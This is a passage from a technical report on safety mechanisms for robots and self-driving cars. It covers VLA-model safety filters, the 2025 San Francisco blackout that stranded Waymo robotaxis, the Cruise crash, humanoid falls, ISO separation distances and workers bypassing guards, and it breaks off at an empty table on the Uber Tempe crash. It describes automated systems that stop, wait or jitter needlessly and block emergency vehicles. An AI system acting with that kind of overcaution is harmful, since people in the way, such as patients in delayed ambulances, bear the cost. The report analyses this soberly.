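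With γ set to 0.9, a clearance of 10 cm beyond the safety margin may shrink to 1 cm in one command, but no further. If the predicted path breaks this condition, the software changes the whole chunk as little as needed to meet it. The model then continues from the corrected chunk, so its remaining steps can adapt the other commands and the arm can start to turn early instead of swerving at the last moment.

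English and colleagues report 82.8% collision avoidance and 81.6% task success for their method, compared with 77.9% and 68.1% for AEGIS. On the Long suite, task success was 76.8%, compared with 43.8% for AEGIS, which is consistent with the method keeping the arm closer to movements the model was trained on.

However, the comparison favours the new method, which took the obstacles' exact positions from the simulator. The AEGIS figures match those Hu and colleagues published for a version that had to find obstacles with cameras. The new method also seems to have had more time, since it averaged 484 steps on one Object task, whereas Hu and colleagues stopped Object episodes after 300. The gain on the Long suite is still promising, but a fair test would give both methods the same information and time limit.

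A filter that works outside the model can also benefit from predicting the results of the robot's actions. *Detecting Is Not Choosing* (2026) tested one that made these predictions with an exact simulator. The filter raised safety in all eight combinations of model and benchmark, by 11.5 to 30.8 percentage points. On LIBERO-Plus-10, π0.5's safety rose from 65.7% to 91.4%, while its task success fell by only 2.9 points. A real robot has no exact simulator, so these results show what a filter could achieve with good predictions.

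### Why results for the same filter differ

Published results for AEGIS on SafeLIBERO vary widely. The table averages both levels.

| Test | Model | Collision avoidance | Task success | Success without collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues, all movements | π0.5 | 68.9% | 67.5% | – |
| Hu and colleagues, no rotation | π0.5 | 77.9% | 68.1% | – |
| Park, Hong and colleagues | π0.5 | 64.7% | 62.8% | 47.2% |
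| Park, Zhang and colleagues, imitation of AEGIS | π0.5 | 79.2% | 70.4% | 59.4% |
| *SafeDojo* | OpenVLA-OFT | 85.0% | 32.8% | 29.5% |

The choice of model probably explains most of the low success in the last row. Preventing the hand from rotating makes filtering simpler. Park, Zhang and colleagues' imitation took the obstacle's initial position from the simulator, so it avoided the camera errors that cause many of AEGIS's collisions. Park, Hong and colleagues ran only a fifth as many episodes as Hu and colleagues, so their results vary more by chance.

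Researchers also count collisions differently. Park, Zhang and colleagues count any contact with an obstacle, while English and colleagues judge collisions by where the objects end up, which would miss a light touch. *VLPSA* scans all contacts in the simulation and tries to separate real ones from artefacts of the simulator's simplified shapes. Comparisons between two methods are therefore much more reliable when one team has run both under the same conditions.

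### Training the model for safety

SafeVLA, a method from 2025, trains the model further by trial and error instead of correcting its commands. It scores unsafe behaviour separately, as in the constrained training described earlier. *SafeDojo* compares SafeVLA with AEGIS and with its own method, in which the model practises inside a network that predicts video of what would happen next. All the methods started from the same OpenVLA-OFT model. The table shows results for Level I, the level used in training.

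| Method | Collision avoidance | Task success | Success without collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 63.9% | 52.1% | 39.0% |
| With AEGIS | 81.5% | 32.4% | 28.5% |
| SafeVLA | 71.3% | 54.3% | 45.0% |
| SafeDojo | 72.8% | 64.5% | 53.3% |

AEGIS prevented the most collisions, but the trained models completed more tasks safely. At Level II, which put obstacles in places the training had not covered, SafeVLA and SafeDojo scored almost the same, at 49.5% and 49.6%.

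The trained models learn to continue after avoiding an obstacle, because training rewards them for finishing. But constrained training limits unsafe behavior only on average, and SafeVLA still collided in 29% of episodes. A filter such as AEGIS provides a safety guarantee for every command, but the guarantee covers only the robot's hand and the obstacle, and only if the filter has located the obstacle correctly. It also doesn't guarantee that the robot will finish the task. English and colleagues' method has similar limits.

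Training can also require many collisions. One SafeVLA model accumulated 4,282 unsafe attempts, which is acceptable only in simulation. SafeDojo used 750 recorded unsafe attempts per suite, all simulated, and generated no more during practice. *ShieldVLA* (2026) replaces the penalty on average cost with a network trained to estimate which states are still safe. It then teaches the model to pursue the task in those states and to recover near unsafe ones. Across five benchmarks, this reduced the safety cost by 57% on average compared with SafeVLA and improved task success.

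The two approaches can be combined, since a filter can also correct a trained model. The AEGIS results on OpenVLA-OFT show that the corrections may still reduce task success, so the training would also have to prepare the model for them.

### Hazards that distance cannot express

A barrier around an obstacle can prevent contact, but a robot can cause many household accidents without touching anything it was supposed to avoid. Tabbara and colleagues list spilling a liquid, making a stack unstable, grasping an object from an unsafe side and putting something heavy on a fragile surface.

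They therefore trained a filter that takes its safety rule in words, such as "avoid the milk box". A network takes the camera images, the rule and the proposed command, and estimates whether the robot can still avoid breaking the rule. If the estimate is too low, the filter looks for a similar command with a higher estimate. This is a learned version of the reachability filters described earlier, without their guarantee.

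In a test of placing a block among obstacles, the filter reduced collisions from 76% to 46% of episodes, but success fell from 100% to 40%. In a wiping task, collisions fell only from 84% to 72%, while the share of dirt wiped away fell from 62% to 6%. In both tasks, the arm often jittered in front of an obstacle and made no progress. A scripted controller proposed the movements and kept to the same plan however often the filter intervened, so this failure is closer to deadlock than to a VLA model losing its learned path. The filter did respond to the rule's wording. In a separate test with the block task, the controller steered towards the object named in the rule and an unnamed object in turn, and the arm touched the named object in 26% of runs and the unnamed one in 74%.

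The rules were written in words, but training measured violations by distance because the researchers had no reliable automatic judge for other hazards. They tested eleven networks that answer questions about images by asking each whether the robot had disturbed an object it was meant to avoid. The most accurate network recognised 95% of the safe scenes but only 56% of the failures. A filter that relied on it would miss almost half the failures, though newer networks may do better.

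Training the model is more flexible, since it can penalise a spill without a formula for spilling. Something still has to recognise the spill, and *ShieldVLA* uses safety scores from the same kind of network. The *LIBERO-Safety* (2026) benchmark covers both physical hazards and hazards that depend on what objects are. It found that more varied training data made VLA models safer, but they still misjudged some hazards of the second kind.

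## When is stopping the more dangerous choice?

All the safety rules described so far need a fallback for when a filter finds no permitted command, a camera fails, or a learned policy reaches a situation it cannot handle. In most designs, the fallback is to stop.

Engineers have good reasons to make a machine stop when something goes wrong. A machine that is standing still has no momentum to hurt anyone. Stopping also requires very little information, since the controller does not need to locate people or identify the failed part. Many machines can stop without electricity because power holds their brakes open and springs close them when the power is cut. A stop is also easy to test, since an inspector can press the stop button while the machine is running at full speed and measure how far it travels.

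Stopping is safe only if the machine stays upright without power, nobody runs into it, and nobody needs the space it occupies. A robot arm bolted to the floor of a fenced cell meets all three conditions, but cars and walking robots often fail at least one.

### The minimal risk condition

SAE J3016, the standard for levels of driving automation, defines a self-driving car's fallback state, the *minimal risk condition*, as a stable, stopped state that the car enters to reduce the risk of a crash when it cannot or should not finish its trip. A level 4 car has to reach this state without human help, while a level 3 car may rely on a person to take over.

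The remaining risk depends heavily on where the car stops. Suppose it halts in its lane 80 m beyond a bend, on a road where traffic moves at 30 m/s. A driver who comes round the bend and takes 1.5 seconds to react travels 45 m before braking at 7 m/s². Stopping would take another 64 m, but only 35 m remain, so the driver hits the car at about 20 m/s. On a city street with traffic at 10 m/s, the same driver could stop in about 22 m.

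The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, argues that the standard needs a minimum that a stop must meet to count as a minimal risk condition. If a car simply pauses in a live lane where a human driver would not, Smith thinks it arguably belongs at level 3.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and darkened traffic lights across the city. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that many of Waymo's roughly 1,000 robotaxis there stopped at intersections with their hazard lights blinking.

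According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers halt and take turns. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, about seven for each car in the fleet. But a car can also request confirmation from a remote worker when it is uncertain, and the blackout led many cars to do so at about the same time. The requests piled up, some answers came late, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

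Waymo suspended its service that evening, told the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves. Tow-truck operators told reporters they had spent hours removing Waymo cars before service resumed on Sunday afternoon. Mayor Daniel Lurie said he had heard of Waymo cars blocking some emergency vehicles and had phoned the company's chief executive to get its cars off the road.

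Waymo does not give the number of requests or the length of the waits, so this example of how such a backlog forms uses invented numbers. Suppose remote workers can answer 20 requests a minute and a blackout raises the number of requests from 5 a minute to 25. The queue grows by 5 cars a minute, so after 20 minutes 100 cars are waiting, and the next car to ask will stand in the road for 5 minutes. If requests then fall to 15 a minute, the workers need another 20 minutes to clear the queue.

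A real backlog can grow faster, because a stopped car may block others, which then need help too. Smith noticed that some robotaxis in the pictures from San Francisco were blocking each other. Freeing them may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the software treats each car as independent. Smith adds that a poor system for sorting and assigning requests can cause longer delays than the shortage of workers alone would.

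Before Waymo published its explanation, several experts suspected that the cars had lost their mobile connection to the remote workers. Smith also suggested that the cars might have received the workers' advice and rejected it. This could happen because, as Axios explains, remote workers only advise a Waymo car on the safest action and do not take control of it. An onboard safety rule could therefore overrule a person who can see that the rule is causing harm. Waymo's explanation supports the backlog as a cause, but it does not rule out that the other problems contributed.

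Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution during its early deployment, and says they worked well in smaller outages. It is now giving its cars information about regional power cuts so they cross dark intersections "more decisively". It also promised to revise its emergency plans and its training for first responders. Fewer requests are reasonable if the cars' own choices were usually right, but Waymo doesn't say how often the remote workers disagreed with those choices. The change also removes a check at a time when other drivers and pedestrians are hard to predict.

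The blackout was foreseeable. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road-safety regulator, told reporters that California loses power all the time. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety, called the blackout a preview of what will happen in an earthquake and suggested that Waymo hold mock disaster drills with city officials.

### The Cruise crash

The blackout suggests that a stuck car should get out of the way, but an earlier crash in the same city shows why this cannot be a fixed rule either.

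On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. According to the recall report Cruise filed with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the robotaxi braked hard but still struck the woman before coming to a stop. Its software detected the collision but wrongly classified it as a side impact, so the robotaxi tried to pull over out of traffic with the woman still underneath and dragged her about 20 feet (6 m).

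California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and changed the software so that a car would stay stopped after a crash like this one.

The car pulled over as a safety measure. After a minor collision, such as a scraped door, pulling over protects both the passengers and the traffic behind. In this case, the safe choice depended on what the car had hit, and the car got that wrong. A car that is unsure whether somebody is underneath should stay where it is, because blocking a lane does far less harm than moving with a person underneath. At a dark traffic signal, with nobody hurt, blocking the lane is usually more harmful than moving.

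### Too cautious or unable to see

In July 2026, NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, wrote to the developers of driverless cars about what the agency called a clear pattern of interference with first responders (NHTSA, 2026). He wrote that cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, and failed to recognise flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. He rejected the idea that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases", called for meetings with developers by the end of the month, and said the agency would continue to use its enforcement powers.

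These incidents can have opposite causes.

| Incident | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A car waits for confirmation at a dark signal and holds up an ambulance | Too much caution | Cross or pull over sooner |
| A car drives past flares into a fire scene | Failure to recognise the scene | Better perception and an earlier stop |
| A car stands in front of a fire engine it has not detected | Failure to recognise the vehicle | Better perception, then move aside |

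Making cars less cautious would help in the first case and could make the second worse. The third looks like caution from the outside, so a report that a car blocked an ambulance doesn't show which remedy the car needed. Morrison's letter names no company and gives no separate counts, so it cannot show how much of the problem comes from unnecessary stops. It does suggest that the changes announced after the blackout had not solved the problem across the industry.

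The federal response is still at an early stage. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers* reports that the agency has begun developing national performance standards for automated vehicles and drafting its first major safety guidance for developers since 2017.

States have moved faster. EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) reports that Texas will require licences, emergency response plans and stronger oversight of robotaxi fleets. Moon's *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* (2026) reports that California will penalise companies whose vehicles block first responders for more than 30 minutes.

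The Californian penalty applies to standing still, which most onboard safety rules do not penalize. But its threshold is half an hour, a very long time for someone in cardiac arrest, and a car that blocks an ambulance for ten minutes would stay well below it.

### Robots that fall when they lose power

Unlike a car, a robot can fall over when it stops. A robot can stand without active control if its centre of mass is above its *support polygon*, the area of ground enclosed by its points of contact. In a report on future humanoid standards, the engineering association IEEE (2025) explains that a two-legged robot needs power to stay balanced and changes its support polygon with every step. It may therefore topple if it loses power or something pushes it too hard. The report describes the resulting safety concerns as a main barrier to using humanoids near people.

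For a robot arm, the choice between an immediate power cut (category 0) and a powered stop (category 1) mainly affects whether the arm stays on its path, but for a walking humanoid it can determine whether the robot falls. Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision*, written by Nathan Bivans of the safety company FORT Robotics, warns that the fall may be more dangerous than the hazard that prompted the stop.

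A rough calculation shows why. Suppose a robot of height L falls like a stiff, uniform rod that pivots at its feet. Its head reaches the floor at a speed of

v = √(3gL),

where g is the acceleration of gravity. For a robot 1.7 m tall, this is about 7 m/s, the speed of an object dropped from 2.5 m. If the robot starts with a lean of 5 degrees, the fall takes about 1.2 seconds, so a person beside it has little time to react. With a mass of 68 kg (150 pounds), the robot releases about 570 joules. A real robot's knees may buckle, which shortens its reach, while a heavy box in its hands would add to the danger.

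A humanoid robot half as tall as a full-size one, with the same proportions, has an eighth of the mass, and its fall releases a sixteenth of the energy, or about 35 joules. Only the smaller robot can therefore fall over at a trade fair without much risk.

Rodney Brooks, who built the robot Allen, considers this problem unsolved. His *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* includes a section on what engineers still have to do before people can safely be near walking humanoids. Robotics & Automation News (2025) quotes his advice to stay at least three metres away from a full-size one. That distance is nearly twice the height of the robot in the example, which leaves some room for the robot to stumble before it falls.

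Agility Robotics, a company in Oregon, ran into this problem with its humanoid robot, Digit. The company's *Built for the Real World* says that the third-generation robot at first had only a remote emergency stop. The company then added a safety controller outside the robot, but Digit fell when communication with the controller failed, which created new risks. Agility later put a safety controller on board the robot and added a category 1 stop, which also brings Digit to a controlled halt if the connection breaks.

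Unlike the cruder stop, the category 1 stop works only if the battery, the leg motors and the balancing software still work, and a fault in one of these may be the reason for the stop. The robot also has to finish in a pose it can hold without power, such as sitting.

IEEE proposes classifying robots by what they do after an emergency stop, a fault or a loss of power.

| Level | Response |
|---|---|
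| 0 | Cut power to every component at once |
| 1 | Use brakes to absorb the energy of the movement |
| 2 | Curl up to take up less space and cover dangerous surfaces, whatever is nearby |
| 3 | Observe the surroundings, then plan and carry out a quick, safe move to a safe state |
| 3-1 | The same, with enough reserve power in the joints to do it after the main supply fails |
| 4 | Always operate so that a fault or loss of power will not endanger people nearby |

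The levels are examples for a future standards committee to consider, so no manufacturer has to follow them. A level 4 robot treats a state as safe only if it could lose power there without hurting anyone. For example, it may always lean away from a colleague so that it would collapse in the other direction. This protects people even if a fault leaves no time to react. However, it also restricts the robot throughout its work and might prevent it from leaning forward to hand somebody a box.

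### Digit 5

Until 2026, Agility kept its Digit robots behind physical barriers at customers' sites, which limited the work they could do and how many could fit in a building. In Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026), Daniel Diez, the company's chief business officer, said that nobody can put 150 robots into a warehouse if each needs its own plexiglass walls.

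In September 2026 Agility presented Digit 5, which is meant to work near people without barriers. The robot watches for people and may move out of their way, stop or sit down. It also gives visual and audible signals before it moves. Its response depends on "exactly what sort of human presence is detected", according to Agility's chief technology officer, Pras Velagapudi, quoted in *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026). In a promotional video, Digit 5 drops to its knees when somebody comes round a corner.

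Sitting makes sense for a robot that might fall. It lowers the centre of mass before anything has failed, so a later loss of power should do much less harm. But the robot does no work while it sits. In a busy aisle it might spend much of its shift on the floor, where it could also be in the way. This would be another version of the freezing robot problem.

Agility calls its aim *cooperative safety*. Melonee Wise, then the company's chief product officer, explained in Tech Briefs' *Safety in Motion* (2025) that people and cooperatively safe robots can be in the same place but do not touch the same things, whereas in collaborative work they may handle the same object at the same time. Wheeled warehouse robots stay safe mainly by avoiding contact and stopping when somebody gets too close. Wise said these methods do not transfer easily to humanoids, which are useful because they touch things.

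So far, the evidence that Digit 5 is safe comes mainly from the company. Agility reports more than 65,000 hours of operation at customers' sites, but earlier models logged those hours, and they worked behind barriers. The record is also short compared with the reliability safety engineers expect. The safety controller Agility added to an earlier Digit meets performance level d, which heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* equates to a probability of dangerous failure between one in ten million and one in a million per hour.

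At that rate, a fleet of 500 robots running day and night for a year, or 4.4 million hours, would have between 0.4 and 4.4 dangerous failures of the safety controller. Most would probably injure nobody, because a failure can cause an injury only if someone needs protection at that moment. But this range covers only the controller's safety functions. Digit 5 also relies on sensors and AI software to detect a person, and if they miss someone, it will not sit down to protect them. Agility Robotics acknowledges that it has to measure how often its AI models fail and keep monitoring them after deployment.

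According to Claims Journal, legged humanoids remain less predictable and more dangerous near people than similar wheeled robots. *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One* (Koetsier, 2026) reports that customers can test the claims themselves from 2027, when Digit 5 is due to ship.

### The draft standard for balancing robots

No published international safety standard covers a robot like Digit. MTA's *ISO/NP 25785-1*, a notice about a proposed standard, lists the gaps. The standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes balancing robots, the standards for industrial robots do not address the risks of moving around, and the standard for service robots does not apply to industrial sites.

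The new standard, ISO 25785-1, will set safety requirements for industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power, including two-legged, four-legged and wheeled balancing robots. The draft addresses all significant hazards from intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. It applies only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, so it will not cover a humanoid in a shop or a home. A planned second part will cover integrating the robots into particular applications.

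The document is a committee draft, so national experts are reviewing it and its requirements may still change. It still needs a wider vote and final approval. Novanta is in the working group, and its *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* (2026) says that development began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, which points to completion in mid-2028. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* (2025) gives a timeline of up to four years.

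Novanta adds that the group wants to define safety outcomes and let manufacturers choose the technical means. That would allow both a robot that sits down and one that steps aside, as long as each can be shown to protect people. Until the standard is published, each manufacturer has to show this on its own. If both schedules hold, the first Digit 5 robots will ship before the standard is published.

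### More than one way to stop

The obvious remedy is to give a machine several fallback states and let it choose between them. Each choice requires some knowledge.

| Situation | Least harmful fallback | What the machine has to know |
|---|---|---|
| A car is unsure at a dark signal | Cross in turn, or park out of traffic | Who has priority, and where the road is clear |
| A car has hit something it cannot identify | Stay where it is | That it has hit something |
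| A person walks towards a humanoid | Step aside, stop or sit | Where the person is and is heading |
| A humanoid's battery is failing | Sit down on reserve power | That the supply is failing |

Bivans argues for graded responses of this kind. Today's safety systems have little information about the robot, its surroundings or its goals, so they respond as if the worst case applied and often use the harshest stop. Bivans wants robots to slow down, take another route or pause first, and to keep the full emergency stop for serious cases. FORT sells safety systems and works with Agility on Digit 5, so it has a commercial interest in this view, but the physics of falling supports the argument.

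One objection to more sophisticated fallbacks is that they can go wrong in more ways. Cruise's software had more than one response to a collision and chose the wrong one. Engineers originally chose a plain stop because it needs no such judgement. A sensible design therefore ranks fallbacks by how much working hardware they need. The machine uses the best one its sensors and motors can support, and moves to a simpler one as parts fail. For a humanoid, the simplest fallback is still a fall, so engineers also have to make the fall less harmful, for example with a lighter body or a pose that folds inward.

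### When every machine asks for help

Remote workers can supply some of the knowledge the machines lack, as long as few machines need help at once. Companies can plan for this when the machines' problems are unrelated, because a thousand cars then produce a fairly steady stream of requests. But a blackout gives all the cars the same problem at once, so having ample workers on an ordinary day is little indication of whether there will be enough.

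A company can hire more remote workers, but they couldn't help if an earthquake also disrupted the mobile network. Each car therefore needs a plan for when nobody replies. It might wait for a limited time and then cross carefully, or turn into a side street and park. The company can also first answer requests from the cars causing the most harm, such as those blocking an ambulance or trapping other cars. Smith and the law professor Matthew Wansley have called for emergency plans that cover lost communications and a shortage of remote workers or of crews to retrieve the cars.

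Humanoid fleets may face the same difficulty. Koetsier describes Agility's work with FORT, which gives supervisors a pendant that can stop a robot and aims to extend Digit's awareness beyond its own sensors. Bivans envisages robots that request permission from a site-wide controller before entering a zone. This could prevent some accidents that a single robot could not predict. But if the wireless link fails, every robot on the site may enter its fallback state at once. Seated humanoids would not fall on anyone, but hundreds of them might block the way to an exit.

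### Counting the harm of standing still

Many of these conflicts arise because the safety rule counts only the harm that a machine might do by moving. Suppose a car at a dark signal has a risk r of injuring somebody if it crosses on its own judgement, and a smaller risk c if a remote worker confirms first. While it waits, it adds a risk s per minute, because somebody may run into it or an ambulance may be stuck behind it. Waiting for w minutes is the safer choice if

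c + sw < r, or w < (r − c)/s.

Suppose r is 10 in a million, c is 2 in a million, and s, the harm of waiting, is 3 in a million per minute. The car should then wait if it expects an answer within about 2.7 minutes. If an ambulance arrives behind it and s rises to 100 in a million per minute, the limit drops to about five seconds. If the designers leave out s, the car waits no matter how long the queue is.

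This calculation still puts safety before the passenger's journey, because it weighs only one danger to people against another. It requires information such as the length of the queue for remote help and whether an emergency vehicle is behind the car. The first of Waymo's changes has a similar effect, since a car with data about a regional blackout can allow for a long queue and has less reason to request help.

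A realistic value for s is hard to find. A collision leaves a damaged car and a police report, but a patient who reaches hospital four minutes late may never appear in a company's safety record. The company is also more likely to be blamed for a crash than for a delay, so it has a reason to set s too low. Fines for blocking first responders give it a reason to raise s, but they would reflect the harm more accurately if cities also recorded how long each blockage lasted and whom it delayed.

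## What does the safety priority cost at work, and why do people weaken it?

A needless stop in a factory rarely hurts anybody, but it wastes the time of workers who can often switch the safety function off. How much time they lose depends largely on the distance the robot must keep from them. An international standard gives a formula for this distance.

### How far away a robot has to stay

In *speed and separation monitoring*, a robot works without a fence while sensors measure its distance from anybody nearby. ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification reproduced by Certifico, defines the *protective separation distance* as the shortest distance allowed between a person and any dangerous moving part of the robot. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) explains that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2 absorbed this specification and put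 the distance formula into a binding annex. The standard itself is only one voluntary way of meeting European machinery law, according to BSI's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), but European countries have to withdraw conflicting national standards by March 2027.

Zhang and colleagues, who checked their robot arms against this rule, list the terms. The required distance is

S = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + S_s + C + Z,

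where v_h and v_r are the speeds at which the person and the robot approach each other, T_r is the time the system takes to react, and T_s is the time the robot takes to brake. The table works out an example.

| Term | Meaning | Example | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| v_h(T_r + T_s) | How far the person walks before the robot has stopped | 1.6 m/s for 0.1 s + 0.3 s | 0.64 m |
| v_r T_r | How far the robot moves before it starts to brake | 1.0 m/s for 0.1 s | 0.10 m |
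| S_s | How far the robot moves while braking | From 1.0 m/s to rest in 0.3 s | 0.15 m |
| C | How far a body part can intrude before the sensor detects it | Allowance | 0.20 m |
| Z | Errors in the measured positions of person and robot | Allowance | 0.10 m |
| S | Required distance | | 1.19 m |

The distance the person could walk makes up more than half of the total, even if they are standing at a bench with their back to the robot. The 1.6 m/s comes from another standard, ISO 13855, which sets that speed for a walking person and 2.0 m/s for a reaching arm. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) quotes that standard's rule for light curtains, which are rows of beams that detect objects passing between them. If the smallest object a curtain can detect is d millimetres wide, C is 8(d − 14) millimetres. A curtain that detects objects down to 40 mm wide therefore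 needs an allowance of 208 mm, close to the 0.2 m in the example. For a walking humanoid, T_s also depends on its gait and balance at that moment, so engineers have to use the longest stopping time they have measured.

A slower robot travels less far before stopping. It also stops sooner, so the person has less time to walk towards it. With the same brakes and allowances, the distances are as follows.

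| Robot's speed | Required distance |
|---|---|
| 2.0 m/s | 2.22 m |
| 1.0 m/s | 1.19 m |
| 0.5 m/s | 0.79 m |
| 0.25 m/s | 0.61 m |
| Almost zero | 0.46 m |

*Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) uses the rule to set a speed limit for each distance, which corresponds to reading the table from right to left. When a worker is 0.8 m away, the robot may move at about 0.5 m/s. Below 0.46 m it has to stand still, and the worker may then come as close as they like, because the rule applies only to moving parts.

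The designer of a barrier filter uses α to set how cautious it is. Here the standard fixes the person's speed, and the brakes and sensors determine most of the rest, but the designer still has some discretion. Zhang and colleagues assumed that a person at their small table would approach at no more than 0.8 m/s, which gives a distance of roughly 0.35 m. At 1.6 m/s, the distance would be about 0.53 m.

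The distance also changes as the robot ages. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) gives an example in which a robot needs about 1.90 m at first. It needs 2.86 m once its brakes have weakened, its sensors have become less accurate and its reaction time has grown by 0.06 seconds. The weaker brakes account for 0.70 m of the increase. A worker 2 m away, previously just far enough from the robot, is now 0.86 m too close.

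### What the distance costs in time

The simplest way to apply the rule is to calculate the distance once, for the robot's normal speed, and stop the robot whenever anybody comes closer. Adjusting the speed continuously can save a lot of time. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2022 study by Scalera and colleagues in which a controller continuously recalculated the zone around a robot arm. This shortened the total task time by up to 60.8% compared with a fixed zone, and up to 26.5% compared with another method that adjusted the zone. These are the best results from tests with a single arm, where the software was simply given the person's position.

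Adjusting the speed doesn't help much if the software always assumes the worst case for the person's movement. In *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026) simulated an arm moving objects for 15,000 seconds near a person whose movements they had recorded. With a standard module, which assumed that the person was always approaching at 1.6 m/s, the arm ran at 15% of its normal speed on average and completed 41 rounds, about one every six minutes. With a barrier filter that used the person's measured speed and acceleration, and could also move the arm off its path, it completed 994 rounds, or one every 15 seconds.

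The filter made some wide detours, which could bring the arm into contact with equipment or confuse the worker. Parma and colleagues therefore designed a second controller that slows the arm along its path and limits how far it may stray. This reduced the average deviation by 63%. The comparison with the standard module probably exaggerates the filter's benefit in a real factory, because the recorded person could not step back to let the arm finish, as a worker might. The filter also both predicted better and could leave the path, so the comparison doesn't show how much each difference contributed to the gain.

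Bajrami and colleagues measured how much the safety priority slows work in two working factory cells. In each, a laser scanner monitored two areas on the floor. The robot slowed when somebody entered the outer area and stopped when they entered the inner one. A large inner area gives the robot room to stop from a higher speed, but people just walking past often trigger stops. A smaller one avoids many of these stops, but the robot must then move more slowly or brake harder.

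With the brakes from the example above, reducing the radius from 1.744 m to 1.435 m would lower the top speed from about 1.57 to 1.27 m/s. Suppose this cuts the number of stops from 20 an hour to 5, and each stop delays the robot by 10 seconds. The robot would then get about 2% more done if it spends a tenth of its working time at top speed, but about 7% less if it spends half its time at top speed.

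Bajrami and colleagues looked for the best size by filming each cell for several shifts, distinguishing people working at the robot from people walking by, and calculating how often each possible area would have stopped the robot. In one cell, the software proposed the reduction in the example, from 1.744 m to 1.435 m, which still met the distance rule. Productivity rose by 9% on average across the two cells. Confidentiality agreements prevented the researchers from publishing the full data, and with only two cells, other changes on the shop floor may have contributed to the increase.

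The camera only produced a proposal for a safety engineer to review and never controlled the robot, so a mistake by the software could not make the cell less safe. Even so, the researchers found no companies willing to try it beyond the two that took part. Companies worried about data protection, and those two were reluctant to change a safety concept that had already passed its acceptance test, because any change requires a new risk assessment. In a 2025 survey of German firms that install robots, cited by Bajrami and colleagues, 75% of respondents said that safety standards limit what collaborative robots can do, but only 32% thought it worthwhile to reassess a running cell using data. A cell can keep an unnecessarily large safety zone for years because correcting it officially is so much trouble.

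### Guards that people switch off

Workers can also save time unofficially by disabling the guard. They may tape down a switch, leave a spare key in a lock or remove a fence panel. Most available figures cover industrial machines in general, not just robots, but the guards and the reasons for disabling them are similar.

For *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery* (2006), Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues surveyed about a thousand German safety experts and examined roughly 200 machines. According to DGUV, the umbrella organisation of Germany's statutory accident insurers, the experts' answers implied that people had tampered with the guards on at least 37% of stationary industrial machines, permanently or for certain jobs.

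DGUV's research institute repeated the question between 2020 and 2022. *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, published in 2024, reports answers from 839 people, most of them safety professionals. On average, they estimated that workers disabled guards on 27.2% of machines, temporarily on 17.2% and permanently on 10%. Permanent tampering is especially dangerous because it also affects people who don't know about it.

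More than half of the respondents believed that tampering had declined over the previous decade, but the two averages don't prove that it had. The earlier study concentrated on metalworking machines, and the new estimate for the wood and metal industries was 39.6%. Both averages are also based on estimates by people who volunteered to answer, rather than counts from a random sample of machines.

The reasons for disabling guards are more consistent. Respondents most often named troubleshooting (63.3%), setting up and adjusting (52.1%) and repairs (51.1%) as the jobs for which people disable them. All three usually require a worker to watch the machine move from close up, but the guard is designed to stop it when anyone gets close. KANBrief (2012), a newsletter on safety standards, attributes much of the tampering to machines that have no safe mode for such work. People also disable guards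 on machines that have a safe mode, typically because it blocks their view or slows them down too much.

How often people disable a guard also depends on its type. About 45% of respondents said that people often or permanently disabled movable guards, such as doors that stop the machine when opened. Only 15% said this of devices such as light barriers, which get in the way less.

Managers often know that guards are disabled. Half of the respondents knew of a case in which a superior had been aware of it, and only 17% could rule this out. Where managers tolerated tampering, it affected 33% of machines, and 36.8% of respondents reported an accident caused by it. Elsewhere, the figures were 22.9% and 17.9%. The managers' attitude may not explain the whole difference, because companies with badly designed machines or tight deadlines may have both more tampering and more tolerant managers. About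 a fifth of respondents had also seen manufacturers' staff disable guards, usually while installing or testing a machine.

### The crash in Tempe

The engineers who build a safety system can also weaken it, for understandable reasons. At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a test car run by the ride-hailing company Uber killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own self-driving system, and an employee sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs what the car did.

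Uber's engineers worried that the software would brake violently for dangers that did not exist, so they restrained it. The software could brake at no more than 7 m/s², although the car could manage about 9 on that road, and it could increase its braking by no more than 5 m/s² every second. If avoiding a collision required more than this, the software did not brake hard for one second. During this *action suppression*, it checked whether the danger was real and looked for another path, while the employee was supposed to take over. The car gave no warning when the second began. If the collision was still unavoidable afterwards, the car sounded an alert and slowed down gently, rather than braking hard to make the impact less severe.

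| Time before impact | Speed | How the software classified the woman | What the car did |
|---|---|---|---|
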